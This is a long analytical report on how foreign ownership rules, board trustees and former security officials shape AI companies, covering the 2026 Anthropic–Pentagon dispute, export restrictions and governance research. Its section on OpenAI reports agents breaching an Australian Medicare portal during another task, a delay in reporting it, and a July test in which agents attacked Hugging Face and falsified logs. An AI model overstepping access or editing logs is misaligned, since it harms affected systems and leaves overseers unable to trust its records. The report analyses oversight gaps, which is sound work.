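If the foreign fund held 6 percent and had no board seat, a board resolution would normally be enough. The board would name the fund, record its shares, and certify that the fund can be kept away from classified information. It would recertify this every year. The company would have to report the stake, because the long-standing version of the SF 328 asks about foreign holdings of 5 percent or more, but the agency might conclude that the fund has no real influence.

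At 30 percent with a seat, the usual remedy would be a security control agreement, as long as Americans still control the company. At least one cleared outside director would join the fund's representative on the board. But 30 percent can amount to control if the other shareholders are scattered and rarely vote. If h is the fund's share of the votes and t is the proportion of all other votes that are cast, the fund wins a simple majority, even with everyone else against it, when:

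h > t × (1 − h), which means t < h / (1 − h)

With 30 percent of the shares, the fund wins if fewer than 43 percent of the other votes are cast. With 6 percent, turnout among the others would have to fall below about 6 percent. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 800.208 Control*, which applies to the government's separate reviews of foreign investment, includes a "dominant minority" in its definition of control for the same reason. If the agency found that the fund effectively controlled the company, it would probably require a special security agreement. It would be less likely to require one if an American founder held 40 percent.

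At 60 percent, the fund can elect the board, so a resolution or a security control agreement would no longer be enough. A special security agreement would keep the fund's directors in a minority, but a proxy agreement or voting trust seems more likely for a foreign government's fund and a company with top secret work, because it removes the fund from management altogether. The fund couldn't avoid this by not voting. *904.7101 Definitions*, part of the Energy Department's contracting rules, counts a foreign government's power over the choice of officers, trustees or a board majority "whether exercised or exercisable".

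Some rules, including one in arms-export law, do set a numeric threshold. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.65 Foreign ownership and foreign control* counts a firm as foreign-owned when foreigners hold more than 50 percent of its voting securities, and has a separate test for foreign control. A company could therefore be below the ownership threshold for exports but still need a FOCI remedy.

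Anthropic's share structure would complicate the example. Its founders' Class F share carries 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, so a fund with 60 percent of the Class A shares would have only 0.6 × 49.9, or about 30 percent of the vote, and couldn't elect a director without the founders' support. An agency might still want more than a board resolution, since a foreign state would own most of the company's Class A capital. If the founders lost that voting power, the fund could elect the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, and the agency would have to review the remedy.

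The fund would probably also face a review by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of agencies led by the Treasury. The committee examines foreign takeovers and some smaller investments, even if the company does no classified work. If the company does classified work, the two reviews proceed in parallel.

### Which state funds have invested in AI developers?

Several AI companies have taken investment from state-backed funds. Anthropic named the Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's GIC among the investors in its September 2025 funding round. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company with state backing, joined OpenAI's round in October 2024. In December 2024, xAI listed MGX and the state funds of Qatar and Oman among its investors. Such announcements usually give the total raised but not each fund's stake, so readers can't tell from them how close any fund is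 to a 6 percent stake. None of Anthropic's six directors in September 2026 represented a state fund.

The larger stakes in the example are unrealistic for the biggest developers. At Anthropic's market value of about $2 trillion, a 6 percent stake would cost $120 billion and a 60 percent stake would cost $1.2 trillion, more than the total assets of most state funds. A fund could buy a controlling stake in a small developer much more easily.

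A small investor may still have influence over a company that hopes for more of its money. WIRED reported in July 2025 that Amodei had written to staff that the prospect of future funding could give Gulf investors some soft power even if they held no formal rights. FOCI reviewers can consider this kind of dependence, but it is harder to detect than a board seat. A director who has worked in the region may notice when a minister's polite request is really a condition for funding.

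The government may soon examine foreign influence in many more companies. Venable's *Foreign-Owned Defense Firms Take Note* (2026) reports that on 7 May 2026 the Defense Department proposed extending FOCI requirements to contracts with no classified work. A senior official could apply the requirements even to commercial contracts that might endanger national security. An AI company that sells the Pentagon an ordinary office assistant might then have to disclose its foreign investors and accept one of these remedies. CODSIA (2026), a group of defence-industry associations, supported the proposal's aim of protecting sensitive data.

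### How a voting trust differs from Anthropic's Trust

A voting trust and Anthropic's Trust both separate the power to choose directors from the ownership of the business. The voting trust does this to prevent a foreign owner from getting access to government secrets, while Anthropic's Trust is meant to keep the company to its public purpose.

| | Government-approved voting trust | Anthropic's Trust |
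|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the trustees | The US government must approve each one | The existing trustees, after consulting Anthropic |
| Who can serve | Cleared US citizens who live in the country and have no earlier ties to the company or owner | People with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security; Anthropic has announced no clearance requirement |
| Whose interest they serve | They protect classified information and run the company for the foreign owner's financial benefit | The company's public purpose |
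| Place on the board | All trustees are directors | Trustees elect directors |
| What they may block | Almost anything the foreign owner's votes could block, plus decisions they can defeat as directors | No ordinary business decision; they can remove directors they elected |
| Who checks them | A federal agency, at least once a year | Anthropic and its shareholders, under the trust agreement |

The trustees of a voting trust have more direct control. They cast all of the foreign owner's votes and also vote as directors. The owner can reserve the right to approve a few major steps, such as a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of most of the company's assets. On all other matters, the owner must let the trustees act independently, though they may consult each other.

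The trustee in the earlier example wanted to stop a contract to install a powerful model in a friendly government's data centre. Trustees of a voting trust could vote the contract down in the boardroom, but their legal task gives them much less reason to object if the model contains no classified information. Anthropic's trustees, whose purpose covers the danger, would have to persuade directors to act on it. A company could in theory have both bodies, but the government would then have to decide whose votes prevail when they disagree.

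### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It asks every company that trains and deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and prevent it from breaking into other systems
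- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs

The accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The government has appointed no common auditor, and there is no single method of testing (Kumari, 2026, *US AI accord*). Instead, the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

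No one on the board committee has to hold a clearance or have a background in security either. Anthropic and OpenAI already had board committees for safety, so the fourth layer may change little for them. The outside auditor could change more, by giving directors an account of the company's controls that doesn't come from management. But the company chooses the auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a valuable client has a reason to be lenient. Under the commitments quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor's reports go to the board committee, with no promise to publish them.

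In early October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the companies that signed the AI accord to discuss how to carry it out. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the dates they set.

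| Deadline | What the companies said they would do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates make the promises easier to check, but two months after signing, the companies had still only committed to hiring auditors. The promise about the board committee is worded more weakly than the rest, since the companies will only "aim" to have it meet. A company that misses a date faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's displeasure, whereas a cleared contractor that refuses a FOCI remedy can lose its access to classified information and therefore its classified business.

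### The Chinese state's place in technology companies

In China, the state can put its own people inside a private company even if the company has no foreign owner and does no classified work. One method is a special management share, often called a golden share. A state-backed fund buys about 1 percent of a subsidiary and gets the right to name a director.

Reuters reported in August 2021 that three state entities had bought 1 percent of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, through a joint company. The state entities placed an official who had worked at China's internet regulator on the subsidiary's three-member board. In January 2023 the Financial Times reported a similar 1 percent stake in a media subsidiary of Alibaba. Both groups develop leading AI models, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen. But the stakes are in businesses that publish news and video,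 and TikTok has described the ByteDance stake as a condition for a Chinese media licence. The stakes are good evidence that the state wants influence over online content, but much weaker evidence that it decides how the companies train their models.

The ByteDance case also shows why the US regulation sets no percentages. A 1% stake normally gives an investor no influence, but the right to name one director in three gives it a lot. If a foreign fund held the same rights in a cleared American company, a board resolution would not be enough.

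The second method is a committee of the Chinese Communist Party inside the company. Chinese company law requires companies to provide the conditions for party organisations to operate, and the party's constitution calls for such an organisation wherever at least three full members work. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. Its role in a private company is less formal and varies a lot. It may do little more than organise study sessions, or its secretary may be a senior executive whom the founder consults on anything that could upset officials.

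There is much less public evidence about the newer AI developers, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. State money is easier to trace than party influence. In March 2025, for example, state-backed investors in Hangzhou put money into Zhipu, now called Z.ai. An ordinary investment like that may give the investors no special rights, but a young company that depends on local officials for funds and computing power has good reason to listen to them.

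American rules also let a security agency influence who joins a company's board. But a US company can usually avoid those rules by giving up classified work, and the approved directors are there to protect secrets rather than to represent the ruling party. A Chinese developer has no comparable option, because party organisations and state regulators can influence companies whether or not those companies do government work.

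## What did this expertise achieve in the 2026 disputes between AI companies and governments?

Passing a government's security checks doesn't protect a company from that government. The Pentagon's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret clearance, yet in March 2026 the Pentagon declared the company a risk to national security. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how this happened in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In June, Anthropic had a second dispute with the U.S. government, over exports, and an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal. Both companies had recruited former security officials before any of this began.

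### Anthropic's two limits on military use

By January 2026 the Pentagon could use Claude for purposes that Anthropic forbade to its ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. Two prohibitions remained, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines would kill without a person making the decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivering it.

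In autumn 2025 the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei then spent three months exchanging emails and draft terms with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that existing law was not written for surveillance by AI, and that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch if it wanted another supplier.

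The Pentagon held that the law and its commanders should set the limits, and that suppliers should not add their own. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered on 9 January that every AI contract permit "any lawful use". Joel Thayer, a lawyer quoted in the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended this view, accepting that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but not that it may embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". A commander can't wait for a supplier's opinion mid-operation. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. If that is accurate, it was a poor offer to a military customer, even though Anthropic had no technical means of stopping anyone who didn't call.

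On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and the company's concerns "understandable", but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. He threatened that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

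Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

Agencies from the Treasury to NASA began cutting off Claude within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which two members of Anthropic's advisory council used to lead, issued stop-work orders to the company. The agency's officials were following an order from the president, regardless of any goodwill they still had toward its former heads.

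More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. The company told the court that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Since government contracts bring in less than 1 percent of its revenue, most of that loss would have come from contractors and other private customers. Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, which limited the damage.

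### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Section 3252 of Title 10, the title of federal law on the armed forces, stems from a 2010 concern in Congress that attackers could reach military networks through suppliers. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive system. Before using it, the secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and notify Congress.

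Lin ruled on 27 August that Anthropic did not fit this definition. The government's entire rationale came from a four-page memorandum in which Michael called the company a "hostile party" that might disable Claude during a war. Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, and the government's lawyers backed away from the claim. Their remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust Anthropic, partly because of what the company had said to the press.

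Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Her best evidence includes an email about the contract that Michael sent to Amodei on 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum. He wrote, "I think we are very close here." An official who feared sabotage is unlikely to have been so keen to sign. Lin did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she accepted that it is free to choose its AI suppliers.

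The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader because it covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may interfere with a system, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld Hegseth's use of this law by two votes to one.

According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's judgement was reasonable. They were persuaded that it was because Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would breach its terms of use.

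Lin had given little weight to what appear to be the same events. In her account, the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had raised a question with a military contractor about Claude's use in an operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

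| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the Pentagon acted, in the court's view | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Procedural steps the Pentagon skipped | Counted against it | Harmless |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against its use | Designation in force |

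The majority's strongest point is that training gives a model tendencies nobody can fully predict, and a refusal at the wrong moment could lead to deaths. "This is a fundamental black box," Judge Neomi Rao remarked at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the same is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than the others. If unpredictability is enough to justify exclusion, the Pentagon could reject almost any AI company whose terms it dislikes. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* similarly warns that the law could now be used against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

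Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing by all the court's active judges. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Morse thinks the court will probably grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the other judges could adopt the argument in Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson's dissent, which would have required malicious intent under this law too.

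The Pentagon has moved to other suppliers. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it was due to take all its classified AI work off Claude by that month. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). These restrictions go well beyond the two limits in the court record. Both accounts could be true, because Anthropic offered to drop its other restrictions in a deal the two sides never completed.

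Other parts of the government kept working with the company throughout. Senior White House officials met Amodei in April to discuss Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, and news reports at the time said the NSA was deploying it. In late 2026 Anthropic began offering Mythos 5.2 to vetted public-sector security teams through a cloud service reserved for US government work. Some participants in an earlier trial had reported at least 129,000 confirmed flaws in four months, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026), although Anthropic did not say how serious the flaws were or how many had been fixed. Agencies' strong demand for Mythos seems to have protected the company's relationship with the government at least as well as any adviser could.

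### What former officials did for Anthropic

The most visible help came from people outside the company. Former CIA director Michael Hayden signed a public letter calling the designation an inappropriate use of executive authority, according to Gizmodo's *Former Military Officials, Academics, and Tech Policy Leaders Denounce Pentagon's Tactics*. The letter argued that such designations exist to keep out companies beholden to Beijing or Moscow. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army who now runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Gizmodo that using one against an American company set a dangerous precedent.

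In March, a group of former secretaries, generals and other military officials asked to file a brief in the California case (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Former Secretaries, Generals, and U.S. Military Officials seek to file amici brief*, 2026). The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists 15 outside briefs for Anthropic on 22 April. Three came from people with security careers: a group of former senior national-security officials, a group of former secretaries of the armed services, and Leon Panetta, who has led both the CIA and the Pentagon and who filed jointly with the Institute for Security and Technology. One outside brief, from Thayer, supported the government.

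The former senior officials objected to punishing a company for its beliefs about the dangers of certain uses of AI. In a passage quoted by the Society for the Rule of Law, some of whose officers signed the brief, they accepted that the Pentagon could contract for a product other than Claude. These officials have had to defend the country, so their objection answers the charge that only Silicon Valley idealists were worried.

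This expertise had no clear effect on the outcome. Anthropic won in California and lost in Washington with similar support in both places. When Lin considered whether the government's actions would frighten others into silence, she drew on briefs from trade associations and from 38 people who work in AI. The judges in Washington had already refused in April to suspend the designation. They did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", and they gave less weight to a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company.

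Hayden, Carson and Panetta were not among the 11 people Anthropic named to its advisory council in August 2025. A company can evidently get public support from former officials it hasn't appointed, if they think the government has overstepped. Such supporters may be more persuasive than appointees, because nobody can say that the company pays them.

The easiest contribution to trace within Anthropic is the account that Heck, an employee, gave the court of the meeting with Hegseth. The government did not dispute it. She recalled that he said nothing about Claude being unsafe, insecure or open to compromise, which helped Lin conclude that the security concerns were a later justification. People who have worked around government are used to taking careful notes in tense meetings, and here that ordinary skill produced evidence that no outside brief could supply.

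Lin mentions no trustee or council member in the statement of facts. We can't infer what they did from this omission, because a judge deciding whether the government retaliated has no reason to ask who advised Amodei in private. Richard Fontaine might have told Amodei that Hegseth was bluffing or that he was serious, or he might have first learned of the ultimatum from the news.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

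OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, hours after the break with Anthropic. On 8 July it published a statement of principles covering this work. Its contracts prohibit mass domestic surveillance, the use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems" and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

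As written, these limits closely resemble the ones for which the Pentagon had just excluded Anthropic, with one more added. Amodei did not consider them equivalent. In an internal memorandum that leaked in March, he called the agreed safeguards "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them, though he was not a neutral judge, having just lost the business to OpenAI. Some OpenAI employees also supported Anthropic's challenge to the Pentagon, joining Google employees in a brief to the appeals court. They wrote in a personal capacity, and their brief was not a judgment on OpenAI's contract.

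Several things could explain why the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's limits but not Anthropic's. The wording may matter, since a ban on "directing" an autonomous weapon might still allow a model to pick targets for a weapon that something else directs. OpenAI's contract may also settle who decides whether a use breaks the rules. OpenAI wrote in July that companies should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone", which is much closer to Hegseth's view than Anthropic's position was. And if the contract includes the "any lawful use" clause that Hegseth required in January, OpenAI's limits may only restate existing law.

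Politics is another possible explanation. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Amodei wrote in his memorandum that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting the president and for backing AI regulation. Lin's finding of retaliation makes this explanation more plausible, although the appeals court rejected the idea that Anthropic's advocacy was the reason.

OpenAI also had people who knew its customer, the Pentagon. Caroline Zier, who leads its strategic initiatives on national security, was previously deputy chief of staff to a secretary of defense. Someone with that background would know which phrases Pentagon lawyers will contest and which they will accept. Her title alone doesn't show that she worked on the February agreement, and her recorded public work concerns other matters. At a conference in November, for example, she warned American negotiators to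 consider what information they would get from China in return for their own.

### The June restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export restrictions on two of Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department's general authority over sensitive exports comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department can use this authority without finding that the exporter did anything wrong, so Anthropic could not defend itself by pointing out that it was loyal and careful.

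The government had grounds for concern, because the same ability that lets a hospital find flaws in its own software lets a foreign intelligence service find them first. Anthropic's support for export controls made it awkward for the company to object to them in principle. Its practical difficulty was that it could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying.

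An American company might not be able to comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. Export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. If a restriction works this way, a company that sold access to an American bank would need to know the nationality of every user there, which would be harder for customers who buy through resellers.

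A hypothetical example shows why a company might prefer to switch everything off. Suppose a million people use a model and the restriction covers 200,000 of them. A check that correctly identifies 99 percent of those 200,000 would still let 2,000 through, and each could be a separate violation. The company could accept that risk for a minor rule, but probably not when another department already calls the company a threat to national security.

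Anthropic's published totals allow only a rough estimate of the cost. Its revenue averaged about $122 million a day in the first nine months of 2026. If the two models accounted for a fifth of that, which is a guess, each day without them put about $24 million at risk. The loss would be smaller if customers kept paying for older Claude models, and larger if some decided that a supplier the US government can shut off overnight is too risky to build a business on, as David Linthicum suggested foreign customers might.

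The government has since lifted the restriction. Anthropic's relations with the Commerce Department seem to have become easier than those with the Pentagon. In early September, a senior Pentagon official had to reaffirm the blacklist after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). By then Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had moved from the Trust to Anthropic's staff to manage its relations with government, but he had been in the job for only weeks, and Lutnick may have had his own reasons.

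Trustees can't do much about a decision like this, which executives have to make within hours, with advice from lawyers. Earlier advice could have helped more. Someone who had worked on export licensing might have urged Anthropic months in advance to record who its users were, so that it could cut off some of them without cutting off everyone.

### OpenAI's agents in Australia and at Hugging Face

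In October an Australian parliamentary hearing considered the June breach of the government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI's failure to report the breach before September. Unlike the Pentagon and the Commerce Department, the Australian government was dealing with a foreign company over an incident that had already happened.

Australia's legal position was weak in other ways. Criminal laws against computer intrusion usually require that someone intended to gain access, and it isn't clear who that would be if an agent does it while pursuing another task. Data breach laws mostly require the organisation that holds the data to report the breach. Here that was the Australian government, which couldn't report a breach it didn't know about. A parliamentary hearing can question witnesses and embarrass a company, but it can't impose a fine.

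A company can defend some delay in reporting, because its engineers need to find out what the agent did and a false alarm about medical records would frighten people. How far this excuses OpenAI depends on when it discovered the intrusion. If its staff knew in June, they left another government's system exposed for about three months. If they found the traces only in September, they reported promptly and the failure was in monitoring. In either case, an early call would have let Australian officials close the gap and search their own records while those were fresh.

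OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee had a stronger claim to be involved than any body at Anthropic had in the Pentagon dispute, because managers need its approval for actions that affect safety and security. Deciding not to tell a foreign government about a breach is arguably such an action, but managers may see it as a legal or diplomatic matter. If nobody told the committee about the intrusion, Paul Nakasone's experience of responding to intrusions could not have helped the Australians.

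The July attack on Hugging Face, in which the agents falsified logs, grew out of a test that OpenAI had planned. A former head of Cyber Command would have had obvious reason to ask beforehand whether the agents could reach the open internet if the barrier failed, whether a person was monitoring them or the only check was a log they could edit, and who had the authority to cut the power in the middle of the night. Such precautions are standard in military cyber exercises, and asking about them requires no knowledge of machine learning. But a committee member can ask only if the committee receives a plan for the test, and companies run far too many tests for four or five part-time members to examine them all.

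OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack. Outsiders can't tell whether the committee ordered the pause, managers chose it by themselves, or managers chose it because they expected the committee to insist. In the last case, the committee would have succeeded without issuing an order. Minutes of its meetings or testimony from a member could show which happened, and when members first heard of the Australian breach. Paul Christiano was appointed only in September, too late to question the July test.

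Some of this evidence may come out in court. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November, and the company called the suit unfair. That office holds quarterly meetings with OpenAI's executives, and at least one should have fallen between June and late September. Whether anyone mentioned Australia there would be a good test of how useful the arrangement is.

### What can the three cases show?

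Advisers did not prevent any of these clashes. They may still have been useful, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them. Anthropic might have had the same dispute with the Pentagon a year earlier, or signed a contract that it later regretted.

The way these cases come to our attention is also a problem. Suppose that an observer considers it equally likely that advisers help and that they make no difference. If they help, a company has a 40 percent chance of a serious clash with a government in a given year, and otherwise it has a 60 percent chance. The observer picks a company at random and learns that it had a clash. The probability that advisers help should then fall from 50 percent to 40:

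0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4

But people study these companies because they clashed with governments, so the sample would contain only clashes whether or not advisers help. The observer should therefore stay at 50 percent. To learn more, she would need to count the disputes that companies and officials settled privately before anyone heard of them, which they don't talk about.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI avoids part of this problem, since both negotiated with the same department in the same winter and only one reached an agreement. Both had former security officials advising them, so having such people can't by itself explain the different results, though the quality of their advice might. The companies also differed in their politics, their willingness to argue in public and what they were prepared to sign.

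Avoiding a clash may be the wrong measure of success. A trustee who believed that the two limits were right could have advised Amodei to keep them and accept the designation. If Amodei took that advice, the dispute with the Pentagon would be evidence that the trustee had influence. Distinguishing this from a case in which nobody listened to the trustee would require a record of what the trustee advised before 26 February, when Amodei answered publicly.

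## Does such expertise improve decisions, and whose interests does it serve?

AI companies don't publish what their advisers recommend, so the best evidence on whether former officials improve decisions comes from other industries. Economists have compared fraud, investment, share prices and contracts across thousands of companies, some of whose directors or chief executives once served in the armed forces or government. None of these measures shows how well someone judges a rare disaster, the skill an AI company most needs from a security expert.

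### Chief executives who served in the military

In *Military CEOs* (2014), Benmelech and Frydman studied 4,013 chief executives of 2,402 American companies between 1980 and 2006. Earlier work by psychologists had linked military service to overconfidence and risk-taking, but a survey had also found that only 23 percent of West Point cadets thought it was hard to get ahead without cutting some corners, compared with 53 percent of civilian students.

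The executives who had served in the military were more cautious. Their companies invested about 8 percent less and spent about 11 percent less on research and development, relative to the sample average. These companies also did better in industry downturns, though they were no more profitable over the whole period. The largest difference was in fraud. Benmelech and Frydman matched their executives to 132 cases in which shareholders had sued over an alleged fraud, and found that military service was associated with a 70 percent lower chance of a new case, relative to the average. Such cases are rare, so the difference is roughly three-quarters of a percentage point a year.

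People who choose to join the army may already be more cautious or honest than others. Benmelech and Frydman addressed this by using the US draft for the Korean War, which made men born in certain years much more likely to serve, whatever their character. The results for investment, research spending and downturns mostly held up. But the draft doesn't explain which companies later hired these men. A careful company may prefer a veteran, and might have had few frauds whoever ran it. Benmelech and Frydman therefore claim only an association.

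The veterans in the study also had little in common with a retired general such as Paul Nakasone. They had served an average of less than four years, and fewer than 5 percent had reached the rank of major. The lower investment and research spending came from those who had served for four years or less. Among executives with longer service, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. The study describes people who served for a few years when they were young and then made careers in business, so it provides very little evidence about someone who joined a board after decades in the military.

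### What investors pay for

Research on former senior officials mostly looks at share prices. Luechinger and Moser (2012), in *The Value of the Revolving Door*, followed people who moved between the US Defense Department and listed companies, in either direction, under presidents from George H. W. Bush to Barack Obama. They estimated how far each company's share price departed from its usual behaviour when the news came out:

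abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α and β describe how the share normally moves with the market. If a share usually moves 1.2 times as much as the market (β = 1.2, α = 0), and the market rises 0.5 percent, the share should rise 0.6 percent. If it instead rises 1.4 percent, the abnormal return is the difference, 0.8 percent.

The results roughly match this. Across 85 announcements that someone from a company was joining the Pentagon, the company's stock had an average abnormal return of 0.82 percent over one day and 0.84 percent over two. Across 85 announcements that a company had hired a former Pentagon official, the averages were 0.79 and 1.05 percent, but the statistical evidence for these two figures is weaker.

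Investors often anticipate an appointment, so the share price moves by less than the appointment's full value on the day it is announced. Koch, Luechinger and Moser (2024), in *Prediction Markets, the True Value of the Revolving Door and the US Cabinet*, corrected for this with data from markets where people bet on who would join President Trump's first-term cabinet and President Biden's cabinet. If bettors gave a nominee a 60 percent chance before the announcement, the price change reflects only the remaining 40 percentage points, so a rise of 0.8 percent implies a full value of 0.8 / 0.4, or 2 percent. They found large share-price gains for companies whose executives or directors the presidents chose. But these people were entering government, so the gains don't measure the value of hiring a former official.

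In *Do Politically Connected Boards Affect Firm Value?*, Goldman, Rocholl and So (2009) recorded the political connections of board members at S&P 500 companies and found that share prices rose abnormally after a company nominated a politically connected director. According to PLANSPONSOR, a trade publication, the rise occurred whether or not the nominee had relevant expertise.

The same study includes a test based on the disputed presidential election of 2000. According to *Do Election Results Affect the Value of Politically Connected Firms?* (Janssen, 2014), the test found that companies with Republican connections gained about 3 percent in the days after the outcome became known, while those with Democratic connections lost nearly 3 percent. The outcome had changed the directors' access to the people in power, but not their knowledge. A later paper, *Politically Connected Boards of Directors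 and The Allocation of Procurement Contracts* (Goldman, Rocholl and So, 2013), examined the 1994 election, when control of both houses of Congress changed hands. Companies with directors tied to the winning party then received significantly more government contracts, and those tied to the losing party received fewer.

Janssen found little sign of such an effect among 160 German companies after the 2005 election. He suspects this is because nearly all the German politicians sat on supervisory boards, which advise and control managers but don't run the company. Anthropic's trustees and council members are at least as far from daily management. If he is right, investors might value the trustees' and council members' connections less than those of an American director.

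Research on defence contracts covers people more like those whom AI companies recruit. Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov (2024), in *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, analysed public contracts in 27 countries from 2009 to 2017. Companies with former military personnel from the purchasing country in management won defence contracts worth about 40 percent more. The difference was 88 percent for high-ranking officers and 26 percent for lower-ranking ones. The economists also checked their broader results using cases where a connected person died or retired, because a company doesn't choose when it loses someone that way.

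In developed countries, government contracts won through connections reduced the value of the firm, apparently because managers invested in winning and fulfilling them and missed better opportunities. An AI company could make the same mistake by moving its best engineers to a prestigious military project.

*The Lion's Share* examines an unexpected surge in US defence spending, when companies that lobbied received about a third more in defence contracts than those that didn't. The pattern was similar for companies with board connections. Differences in how quickly companies could expand production did not explain the gap. Favouritism fits these results better than the possibility that connected companies win contracts because their directors understand what the government needs, which would benefit taxpayers too. Such knowledge could still account for part of the gap, and the data can't establish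 a cause.

### Why these numbers don't measure judgement

A higher share price means that investors expect more profit, which may come from a director's good judgement or from her personal connections. A good decision can also lower the share price. If a director persuades the board to delay a release until the model's weights are safe from theft, the company loses sales, and most of the people whom a theft would have harmed own no shares.

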